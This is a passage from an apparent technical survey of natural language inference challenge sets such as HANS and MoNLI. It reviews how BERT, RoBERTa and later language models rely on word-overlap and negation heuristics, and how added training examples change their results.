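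The two copies of BERT-base have nearly the same MultiNLI accuracy, about 84%, but they differ by 73 points on sentences with subject and object swapped. Training runs can differ widely on HANS even when their ordinary test scores are similar, so the frequently quoted 0% on swaps describes one copy, not BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI in general. Both copies also fail on passives, disjunctions with "or", the main clause of a conditional, and sentences that are easy to misread at first, such as the one about the secretary who resigned.

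Chien and Kalita also tested BERT-large, which has twice as many layers. It correctly labeled 83% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 31% of the subsequence pairs and 45% of the constituent pairs. It still scored 0% on "or" and on the main clause of a conditional.

### From errors to a heuristic

BERT averaged 12% accuracy on the 15,000 non-entailed pairs, which is too low for guessing. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that random choice among three labels favours non-entailment once two of them are merged, so a random guesser would get about 67% of these pairs right, not the usual 50%. To be wrong as often as BERT was, a model must be responding to something that the pairs have in common. Accuracy near chance would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have been guessing or might have mastered half of the templates.

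Complete word overlap is the obvious possible explanation for models' answers on HANS, but the pairs are also all short and use the same small set of nouns and verbs. HANS contains no pairs without overlap, so its results alone can't separate these explanations. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the chat model ChatGLM3-6B three MultiNLI examples in its prompt and tested it on HANS. It got 100% of the entailed pairs right and 0% of the others, as the overlap heuristic predicts. But it got only 35.6% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right, about what it would score by answering "entailment" every time, so it probably wasn't comparing the sentences at all.

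BERT may tend to fall back on entailment when the sentences are unusual, although its 84% accuracy on MultiNLI shows that it does not always give the same answer. Bhargava and colleagues found some evidence of this tendency. They took MultiNLI training pairs on which BERT-base had low confidence and garbled 30% of the content words by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping characters. This reduces the overlap between the sentences, so a model using the overlap heuristic should predict entailment less often. Instead, accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on entailments and fell by 10 to 29 points on contradictions. Overlap does have its own effect, but the 11 to 15 points that Ravuru and Srivastava measured are too few to explain BERT's near-total failure on much of HANS, unless the effect is much larger when overlap is complete.

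The results by sentence type also do not fit any single rule. A model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would score 0% on every row of the table. A model that used only the subsequence heuristic should not fail on passives, where the hypothesis is not a continuous string of words from the premise. BERT also did worse on the subsequence pairs than on the constituent pairs, although the subsequence heuristic applies to both. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may have adopted a broad heuristic with exceptions for special cases.

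The second suggestion fits the results on conditionals well. BERT might be strongly biased towards predicting entailment when words overlap, except after certain words such as "if". But nobody predicted these exceptions in advance, which a proper test of such a mixture would require.

### Objections to the test

HANS sentences are repetitive and sometimes odd, so BERT's failure on them may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Some are also hard for people. McCoy and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, excluded 105 who failed simple control questions, and found that the remaining 95 averaged 76% on HANS. In an earlier study, Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MultiNLI. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97% on it.

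However, the workers' errors had a different pattern from BERT's. They correctly labelled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, so difficulty alone does not lead people to choose entailment. The same BERT model also failed on another group's test, which uses comparatives and a different vocabulary. In one pair, the premise is that a cat is not more nasty than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. BERT correctly labelled all of the entailed pairs but only 26–28% of the others. This shows that the failure extends beyond the HANS templates. These sentences are artificial too, though, so the result does not show how often the failure would occur in everyday writing. It might be rare, since few MultiNLI pairs contradict the heuristics.

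Another objection is that BERT's errors may partly reflect how the pairs are labelled. Merging neutral with contradiction removes the doubt about which of the two is right, and McCoy and colleagues got similar results when they merged the labels before training instead of afterwards, with BERT scoring 4%, 2% and 20% on the three groups of non-entailed pairs. But merging doesn't settle whether a pair is neutral or entailed. MultiNLI counts a hypothesis as entailed if an ordinary reader would accept it, and a reader told that the tourists said the lawyer saw the banker might well accept that the lawyer saw the banker. HANS applies a stricter standard to such pairs and to those with "probably". This difference could explain some of BERT's errors on reporting verbs and adverbs, but not its errors on passives.

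Testing a model on distinctions that hardly ever affected the labels in its training data may also seem unfair. The minimum of 50 occurrences per verb pattern ensured that BERT had seen the patterns, but not that it had seen them affect the label. McCoy and colleagues largely accept this and mostly blame MultiNLI. They cite evidence that the pretrained BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a subject from an object, and they doubt that brief fine-tuning erased this ability. BERT also did very well on HANS after they added similar examples to its training data.

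Training data also influences models other than BERT. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, on MultiNLI and then on artificial pairs in which complete overlap always meant entailment. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero. HANS therefore measures how a model behaves after particular training rather than what it could learn to do.

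### Scores of later models

RoBERTa, with its additional pretraining, does much better than BERT after the same fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Bhargava and colleagues trained several models in 2021 with two versions of the training code, a standard one and their own:

| Model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI | HANS, standard code | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 72% | 78% |
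| RoBERTa-base | 73% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80% | 82% |

Four BERT models smaller than BERT-base all stayed at 50–52%. Later results are similar or a little lower. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 75.7% for RoBERTa-large, and in 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava got 74.5% for RoBERTa-base and 52.4% for BERT-base.

RoBERTa, like BERT, makes most of its errors on pairs that are not entailed. In *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI correctly labelled 99.7% of the entailed pairs but 55.5% of the others. Over both labels, it scored 95.6% on the lexical overlap pairs but only 68% on the subsequence pairs and 69% on the constituent pairs. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), DeBERTa, another successor to BERT,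 scored 71.2% on the constituent pairs, but it was trained on SNLI, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

Large language models usually do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) likewise found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly without examples and much better with even one.

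Yuan and colleagues, also in 2024, found that adding examples to the prompt can lower accuracy. Llama 2 70B correctly classified 35–54% of the non-entailed pairs with no examples, depending on the heuristic, but only 2–4% with three. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues took their examples from MultiNLI, whereas Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from the benchmark being tested. If so, a few MultiNLI pairs in a prompt can bias a model towards predicting entailment, much as fine-tuning does.

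The best results come from OpenAI's models. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 without examples got 96–97% of the entailed pairs right. On the non-entailed pairs it got 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80% for constituent. Its accuracy over the whole test was about 90%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% for GPT-4o with a different prompt. Adding a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning raised this to 87% but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%. Min and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater tendency to answer "not entailed", so a higher HANS score does not necessarily mean that a model uses sentence structure better.

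Small models can still score near chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Google's Gemma 3 1B with examples in the prompt. These figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers seldom publish such scores, and Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that NLI benchmarks had become rare in evaluations of large language models.

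## Tests of lexical relations and negation

Unlike HANS, which varies the sentence structure of a pair but not its words, other challenge sets change a single word or add a "not". BERT fine-tuned on SNLI correctly labels 94% of pairs without negation in which one noun replaces a more general or more specific one, but only 2% of pairs in which the same kind of replacement happens under "not".

### Replacing a single word

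INFER's first step, finding the relation between two words, can be tested without negation. For *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. A synonym or hypernym usually gives an entailment. For example, a girl who is very sad is also very unhappy. A word that excludes the original gives a contradiction. Changing "saxophone" to "electric guitar" in a sentence about what a man is holding has this effect because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene.

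All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data, half of them in about 150 examples or more. 8,193 pairs remained after crowd workers checked them. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people get 94.1% of these pairs right, compared with 87.7% for SNLI, but the neural models of 2018 scored much lower on them than on SNLI. Chien and Kalita later ran the same test on their MultiNLI-trained BERT models.

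| Model | Fine-tuned or trained on | SNLI test | Single-word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations) | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI | – | 92.2% |
| BERT-large | MultiNLI | – | 94.2% |

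ESIM seems to have mainly lacked word knowledge, since KIM outscored it and Glockner and colleagues got 85.8% by looking up each word pair in WordNet, without a neural network. ESIM seems to have learned word relations one pair at a time. It was right on 40% of the test pairs whose two words never appeared together in a training contradiction, and on 98.5% of those whose words did so at least 100 times. It scored 96% on colours and 3% on planets, which SNLI's captions rarely mention.

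Chien and Kalita think pretraining is the most likely reason for BERT's higher scores. BERT could have learned from Wikipedia that Mars and Venus are different planets, without needing NLI examples about them. The large model is only two points ahead of the base model here, but it was far ahead on the non-entailed pairs in HANS. They infer that learning word meaning takes fewer layers than learning sentence structure.

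The 92.2% is less impressive than it looks, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions and a model could score 87% by always answering "contradiction". It does count against one shortcut, though. A model that predicted entailment whenever two sentences shared nearly all their words would get only about 12% right. (The stricter heuristics that HANS tests make no prediction here, since the new word is missing from the premise.)

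The test also barely covers the direction of word relations. Drinking champagne entails drinking wine, but the reversed pair is neutral because the wine may not be champagne. Only 47 of the 8,193 pairs are neutral.

### The MoNLI pairs

Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI to test that direction, with and without "not". They made the pairs by hand:

1. They picked a random sentence from SNLI and a noun in it.
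2. They looked up the noun's hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet. They kept those that occur in SNLI's training data and that fit the sentence.
3. For each word they kept, they made two pairs, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with the edited sentence as the premise.

The pairs come in twos, one labeled entailment and the other neutral, so the labels are exactly balanced. After dropping sentences that sounded unnatural and correcting spelling and grammar, Geiger and colleagues had 2,678 pairs. The changed noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 of them, and no word reverses the direction of entailment in the other 1,476. The sentences and vocabulary come from SNLI, so an SNLI-trained model is unlikely to fail because the material is unfamiliar.

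The four models tested were trained on SNLI. CBOW adds up word vectors, and BiLSTM is a standard recurrent network. The last column gives the accuracy each model would have on the negated pairs if it treated them exactly like plain ones, which is 100% minus its accuracy on the plain pairs.

| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI | Plain pairs | Negated pairs | Expected if "not" had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
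| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 35.4% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 26.8% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 13.4% |
| BERT-base | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

All four models score below 50% on the negated pairs, but only BERT scores close to what a model that ignored "not" would. ESIM scores much higher than that, which might mean that it has learned something about negation or only that negated sentences make its answers less consistent.

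### Which rules could give 2.2%

BERT got about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs right. Always answering "entailment" or always answering "neutral" would get half of them right, and picking at random among the three labels would get a third. Relying on word overlap would also get half, since the overlap is the same in both directions of a pair.

BERT gets 98% of the negated pairs wrong using the labels "entailment" and "neutral". To do this, it must respond to which sentence each noun appears in, because nothing else differs between the two versions of a pair. It evidently can, because it gets 94.4% of the plain pairs right. Both scores are what one would expect if BERT finds the word relation but leaves out INFER's reversal under "not", which is how Geiger and colleagues interpret them.

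However, other rules could produce the same score. MoNLI contains no contradictions, so a model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw "not" would score 0% on the negated pairs, even if it knew nothing about word relations. Counting how many wrong answers were contradictions could distinguish this rule from ignoring "not", but accuracy alone can't. To produce that score, the rule would have to apply even when both sentences are negated, and the training data make that less likely. In the sample of SNLI pairs with negation that Hossain and colleagues checked by hand, no contradiction had matching negations in the two sentences. But SNLI has so few doubly negated pairs that it is weak evidence of how BERT handles them.

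BERT might also compare how general the two nouns are without checking whether they are related. "Plants" is a broader word than "flowers", and a model could predict entailment whenever the hypothesis contains the broader word. Such a model would also predict that "holding flowers" entails "holding animals". MoNLI can't reveal this error because all its word pairs are related, so the rule would produce the same high accuracy on the plain pairs and low accuracy on the negated ones. BERT's results on the single-word test suggest that it can distinguish words that exclude each other. However, the BERT model in that test was trained on MultiNLI, and the test was not designed to vary how general the words are.

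SNLI gave BERT little opportunity to learn the reversal, so Geiger and colleagues added MultiNLI, which has far more pairs with negation in both sentences, to the training data. The results were "almost exactly the same". A shortage of negated sentences is therefore an unlikely cause, but a shortage of pairs that require the reversal could still be one. They give no numbers for this result, and because they trained on both datasets together, it is indirect evidence about BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI alone.

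### Negation words that trigger "contradiction"

BERT may ignore "not" in MoNLI, but other tests find that negation words have too much influence on models' predictions. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors that the best sentence-encoding model of the time made on matched MultiNLI pairs. They attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words that led the model to predict contradiction. In one of the negation errors, the premise reports that enthusiasm for a Broadway show "dwindles", and the hypothesis says that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model predicted contradiction, but the correct label is entailment. In another 5% of the errors, the model missed a contradiction that was expressed through antonyms such as "show" and "hide" rather than a negation word.

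They then built tests for these weaknesses. To test negation, they added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The addition is true whatever the premise says, so it can't change the correct label. Six models that predate BERT scored 64–74% on the original matched pairs but 40–52% with the addition.

Much of that drop occurs even without a negation word. When Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" instead, the same models scored 47–58%. Each model scored 3 to 10 points lower on the version with "not". That difference is a better estimate of the negation word's effect, though "false" may also contribute to it. Hossain and colleagues cite a more extreme case from Wallace and colleagues (2019), in which adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy on entailed and neutral pairs to almost zero.

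The evidence about BERT on these stress tests is more limited. Chien and Kalita found that BERT-base trained on MultiNLI averaged 74.3% over the tests for antonyms, word overlap, negation, length and spelling, and BERT-large 77.2%, compared with 68.4% for ESIM. They report that the same categories were relatively hard or easy for all their models. These averages do not give the size of the negation effect. Sentences that end in "and false is not true" are also so odd that a model might fail on them without having a problem with ordinary negation.

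Hossain and colleagues avoided this oddness by negating the main verb. They took 500 pairs each from SNLI and MultiNLI and made three new versions of every pair, with the negation in the premise, the hypothesis or both. Annotators labelled the new pairs because the original label does not determine the new ones. For example, "Two people are working on computers" entails that they are near the computers, but if they are not working on computers, they may or may not be near some.

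| Pairs | BERT, trained on MultiNLI | Most common label | BERT, trained on SNLI | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 83.2% | 35.5% | 89.9% | 33.8% |
| Those with a negation | 83.0% | 50.2% | 89.4% | 54.4% |
| New, only premise negated | 65.6% | 45.8% | 32.6% | 62.0% |
| New, only hypothesis negated | 62.4% | 47.6% | 58.8% | 41.0% |
| New, both negated | 63.6% | 47.0% | 41.8% | 69.8% |
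| All new pairs | 63.9% | 39.3% | 44.4% | 56.5% |

(The test pairs come from the dataset that each model was trained on. "Most common label" is the score from always giving the label that is most frequent in that row.)

BERT does as well on the original pairs with negation as on the rest, which fits the finding that choosing the right label seldom requires understanding the negation. On the new pairs, it drops about 19 points when trained on MultiNLI and 45 points when trained on SNLI, and the SNLI-trained model does worse than always answering "neutral". RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI drops about 21 points, from 87.9% to 66.7%.

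Part of the loss may come from unreliable labels. The annotators agreed less often on the MultiNLI pairs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on the SNLI pairs (0.81). But the labels can't be the main reason, since the loss is much larger on the SNLI pairs.

### How both errors can occur in one model

A single rule can make a model ignore "not" in some cases and overreact to it in others. Suppose the model predicts contradiction when only one of the two sentences contains a negation, and otherwise judges the pair as if there were no negation. In MoNLI both sentences contain "not", so the model ignores it and gets the direction of entailment wrong. In the stress test usually only the hypothesis contains a negation, so the model predicts contradiction.

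Training on MultiNLI would reward this rule because of how negations in the dataset correlate with the labels. The rule is correct whenever the two sentences are otherwise equivalent, as with "The lot had been vacant" and "The lot had not been vacant". Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) found in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* that Qwen3-8B, a much larger general-purpose model, makes this comparison almost without error when two sentences describe the same event. The rule fails when one sentence is more specific than the other. Given the premise that children are not holding flowers, the hypothesis that they are holding plants is neutral, because they might be holding ferns, but the rule predicts contradiction.

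BERT does not strictly follow a rule of answering "contradiction" whenever a pair contains negation. On the new MultiNLI pairs with one negation, that rule would be right 46–48% of the time, while BERT was right 62–66% of the time. When only the premise was negated, the SNLI-trained BERT scored 32.6%, close to the rule's 32.0%, though it may have given different answers. When only the hypothesis was negated, it scored 58.8%, well above the rule's 41.0%.

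The evidence for the two errors also comes from different models, since the MoNLI result is for BERT trained on SNLI and the clearest results on the "and false is not true" test are for older models trained on MultiNLI. A better test would vary the number of negations and their effect within otherwise similar sentences. ScoNe-NLI, a benchmark by She, Potts and colleagues (2023), does this with sets of six examples that have up to two negations, of which none, one or both affect the label. It can also detect a model that, like INFER, checks whether "not" is present but not what it governs.

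### "It is not true that"

Negation can also come before a whole sentence, as in "It is not true that the lawyer danced". Adding this prefix to a hypothesis turns entailment into contradiction and contradiction into entailment. A neutral hypothesis stays neutral, because a premise that leaves open whether the lawyer danced also leaves open whether the negated sentence is true. To label the new pair, a model needs no knowledge of word relations, only the original label and a rule for swapping entailment and contradiction.

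Michael Sullivan (2024), in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, found that transformers fine-tuned on NLI datasets in effect ignore prefixes such as "It is not true that" in the hypothesis. This does not fit the rule about unmatched negations, which would make the models predict contradiction, so the position or wording of a negation seems to matter as well. One possible reason is that crowd workers writing a false sentence put "not" next to the verb and hardly ever begin with such a prefix.

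Sullivan also tried to teach models the swap. Several failed to learn it for even one prefix, despite extensive fine-tuning. Others learned it for one prefix but did not apply it to similar ones. These models had probably learned something about a particular string of words, because a person who understood why the labels swap after "It is not true that" would expect the same after "It is false that". Sullivan concludes that transformers fail to learn logical reasoning for NLI. The results support a narrower conclusion, that this kind of training did not produce a general rule for negating a sentence.

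### Varying the context and the words separately

The closest evidence on how models trained only on MultiNLI handle word relations under negation comes from relatives of BERT. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, used a dataset called NLI-XY, in which the two sentences of a pair share a context and differ in one term. An example is "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". Each pair comes with a label for the monotonicity of its context and another for the relation between its two terms. Together these determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis:

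context → monotonicity → correct label ← relation ← word pair

A model that reasons correctly would use the same two routes. But its prediction may also depend directly on the wording of the context or on the particular words inserted, for instance because "not" often goes with contradiction in training. Rozanova and colleagues add these shortcuts to the diagram as unwanted arrows that lead straight to the model's prediction. To see how much influence each part of the input has, they change one part at a time and count how often the prediction changes:

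effect = (1/|I|) Σ CP(n, n′)

Here I is a set of original pairs n matched with altered pairs n′, and CP(n, n′) is 1 if the model's prediction changes and 0 if it does not. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment. There are four such sets, each with between 14,270 and 25,960 alterations:

| Effect | What changes | What stays the same | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the context | Context, its monotonicity and the correct label | Word pair | 1 |
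| Direct effect of the context's wording | Context | Word pair, monotonicity and correct label | 0 |
| Total effect of the word pair | Words, their relation and the correct label | Context | 1 |
| Direct effect of the words themselves | Words | Context, relation and correct label | 0 |

To measure the total effect of the word pair, for example, "There's a cat on the pc" and "There's a cat on the machine" become "There's a cat on the tree" and "There's a cat on the fruit tree". The first sentence no longer entails the second, so the prediction should change. To measure the direct effect of the words, "students" and "first-year students" in a negated sentence become "people" and "women". The more general term still comes first, so the prediction should stay the same.

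HELP is a dataset of extra training examples for monotonicity, and ANLI and FEVER-NLI are two other NLI datasets.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Prediction changes when it should | Prediction changes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SNLI | 35% | 34% |
| BERT-base | SNLI, then HELP | 36% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | 61% | 34% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI, then HELP | 75% | 28% |
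| BART-large | MultiNLI | 62% | 34% |
| BART-large | MultiNLI, then HELP | 77% | 27% |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI, ANLI | 68% | 29% |
| InfoBERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI | 67% | 29% |

RoBERTa and BART models trained only on MultiNLI respond to the relation between the words, changing their prediction almost twice as often when the relation changes as when only the words change. But in a third of cases, new words with the same relation still change the prediction. This would not happen if the models stored the relation in something like INFER's *lexrel* variable and used nothing else about the words.

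BERT-base seems not to use the relation at all, which is hard to reconcile with its 94.4% on MoNLI's plain pairs. The mismatch probably comes from the particular copy of BERT tested, so the BERT rows deserve little weight. This copy scored 76.6% on SNLI with two labels, whereas the one that Geiger and colleagues trained scored 90.8% with three, even though merging two labels can only raise a model's score. Either the model was trained poorly or its output was misread. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, an earlier version of the study, warn that published models number their labels differently and that errors are possible.

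The word-pair results can't show whether a model handles negation correctly, because they measure whether its prediction changes when it should, not whether its answers are correct. For example, a model that ignores "not" answers "non-entailment" for a negated pair in which the more general word comes first. When the words are swapped, it answers "entailment". Both answers are wrong, but the model gets full credit because its prediction changed when it should have.

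Changing the context is a more informative test. When the context changes from upward to downward monotone, a model that follows the full procedure should change its prediction, while one that ignores monotonicity should keep it. RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI was the least sensitive of all the models to such changes, and BART-large trained on MultiNLI also had low sensitivity. Adding SNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI to the training data did not help RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also among the models least affected by context changes that should not alter the prediction. Rozanova and colleagues call this robustness, but a model that ignored the context would have it too. RoBERTa was slightly less likely to change its prediction when the monotonicity changed than when it stayed the same, a difference they attribute to sampling.

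In the 2023 version, Rozanova and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa predicts entailment whenever the premise has the more specific word and the hypothesis the more general one, regardless of context. BERT appears to do the same on MoNLI. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not estimate how much the relation between the words directly affects the prediction. Some of the altered sentences are also strange. One change of context turns "You can't live without strawberries" into "All strawberries study English", and another produces "I don't want to argue about this in front of oysters". Low sensitivity to context may therefore reflect how models treat nonsense as well as how they treat negation.

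Further fine-tuning on HELP gave RoBERTa and BART the highest sensitivity to context. It also improved their results for word pairs, which Rozanova and colleagues take as a sign of better handling of word relations. Some of that gain may instead come from better handling of context. In a downward monotone context, replacing "sugar" and "brown sugar" with an unrelated pair such as "computer" and "pomegranate" should turn entailment into non-entailment. A model that ignores the context answers "non-entailment" both times, and learning about monotonicity alone would correct this. The fall in unwanted changes, from 34% to 28% for RoBERTa, is better evidence of improvement on the words themselves.

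The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on matched MultiNLI pairs, at least for RoBERTa. With two labels, its accuracy fell from 94% to 67%, about what a model would get by always answering "non-entailment".

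## Experiments that change the training

A model can fail a challenge test because its architecture cannot represent what the test requires, because pretraining did not teach it, or because the model could fit the fine-tuning data without using what it had learned. To separate these explanations, researchers have trained BERT repeatedly while changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, the number of passes over the data, the examples or the network. BERT's failures on word order and negation depend heavily on the fine-tuning examples. About 400 extra pairs teach it that swapping subject and object can change a sentence's meaning, and about 1,000 teach it to reverse its answers on pairs with "not". It is less clear what rule it learns from these pairs.

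### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes, or *epochs*, over the same data. Only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the examples differed. On the matched development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

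On HANS, the copies nearly all did well on the entailed pairs but differed enormously on some of the others:

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
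| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

MultiNLI accuracy doesn't distinguish a copy that gets two thirds of the swaps right from one that gets none. McCoy, Min and Linzen conjecture that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well, so small accidents determine which one a copy reaches. Chance doesn't explain all the failures, though, because every copy got at most 4% of the passives and at most 3% of the pairs with "or" right.

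Incidental details of training other than the seed also matter. The copy that Chien and Kalita trained got 73% of the swaps right, more than any of these 100, so something else about its training probably differed. Bhargava and colleagues note that published HANS scores for BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%, all below the 69% they got with their own code.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the 100 copies fall into distinct groups. They took the weights θ_A and θ_B of two copies and blended them in varying proportions:

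θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

They then measured each blend's loss, the quantity that training minimises, on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Two copies lie in the same *basin* if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other, and are separated by a barrier if it rises in between. Blends of two copies that did well on the HANS overlap pairs had low loss, as did blends of two that did badly, but there tended to be a barrier between a copy that did well and one that did badly. Clustering the copies by these barriers gave two groups, and a copy's group helped predict its HANS accuracy.

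Copies that did well on the constituent pairs tended to belong to the group that did badly on lexical overlap, so the split is not simply between copies that reason and copies that use shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger group as favouring heuristics that require some awareness of grammatical units, and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls grouping by HANS accuracy and grouping by basin essentially equivalent, but Juneja and colleagues found that copies near the boundary between the groups showed intermediate behaviour.

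### Longer training and rare examples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Its MultiNLI accuracy levelled off at about the third epoch, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The versions with the best MultiNLI development scores averaged 62.5% on HANS over five runs.

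Tu and colleagues trace the late improvement to rare training pairs. They count 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues found 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. BERT learned such pairs slowly. Its loss on non-entailed training pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Accuracy on similar development pairs levelled off around the tenth epoch, about when HANS accuracy did.

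Similar timing could be a coincidence, so they also deleted non-entailed training pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell as more pairs were deleted, and after a 6.4% cut most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Deleting the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. This is strong evidence that BERT's partial success on HANS depends on counterexamples in MultiNLI. The cut removed far more than 727 pairs, which suggests that BERT also learns from pairs whose overlap is high but not complete.

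Pretraining matters too, because it lets BERT learn from few examples. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights scored 67.9% on MultiNLI and only 49.9% on HANS.

Training on related tasks at the same time can also help. Adding SNLI and two paraphrase datasets raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%. Most of the gain came from the lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy over both labels rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, while accuracy on the subsequence pairs barely changed, from 52.7% to 53.1%. This fits the explanation, since 85% of the 727 counterexamples are lexical overlap pairs. RoBERTa-base did not gain from the extra tasks.

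### Adding examples

The most direct way to supply missing examples is to write them, as McCoy and colleagues did in the original HANS study. They added 30,000 new pairs, built from the 30 HANS templates, to MultiNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention, which does not represent word order, still failed wherever order matters, clearly because of its architecture.

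To test whether BERT had just memorised the HANS templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some of them from training. BERT still did well on withheld pairs with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". But when the training data included non-entailed passives and no entailed ones, it got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. Training on the HANS templates also improved BERT's results on the separate test with comparatives, greatly for short sentences but only modestly for long ones.

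Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to compare two explanations. Under the *missed connection* hypothesis, BERT represents sentence structure but has not learned that structure matters for inference. Under the *representational inadequacy* hypothesis, its pretrained representations lack the necessary information. If the first is correct, a few examples of one construction should also improve BERT's answers on others, whereas if the second is correct, each construction should need many examples of its own.

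"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) added training pairs made by swapping the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 101 such pairs to MultiNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS examples with subject and object swapped from 19% to 53%, and adding 405 raised it to 100%, while MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the gain did not come merely from seeing odd sentences.

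BERT improved on other constructions too, but it also predicted entailment less often when entailment was correct. The table shows how often BERT predicted entailment before and after training with 1,215 swapped pairs, so that readers can distinguish a better ability to recognize entailment from a general drop in entailment predictions.

| HANS pairs | Entailment correct: before | After | Entailment wrong: before | After |
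|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100% | 86% | 59% | 11% |
| Relative clauses | 99% | 89% | 67% | 17% |
| Conjunctions | 83% | 66% | 55% | 19% |
| Passives | 100% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| All subsequence pairs | 99% | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| All constituent pairs | 99% | 97% | 87% | 82% |

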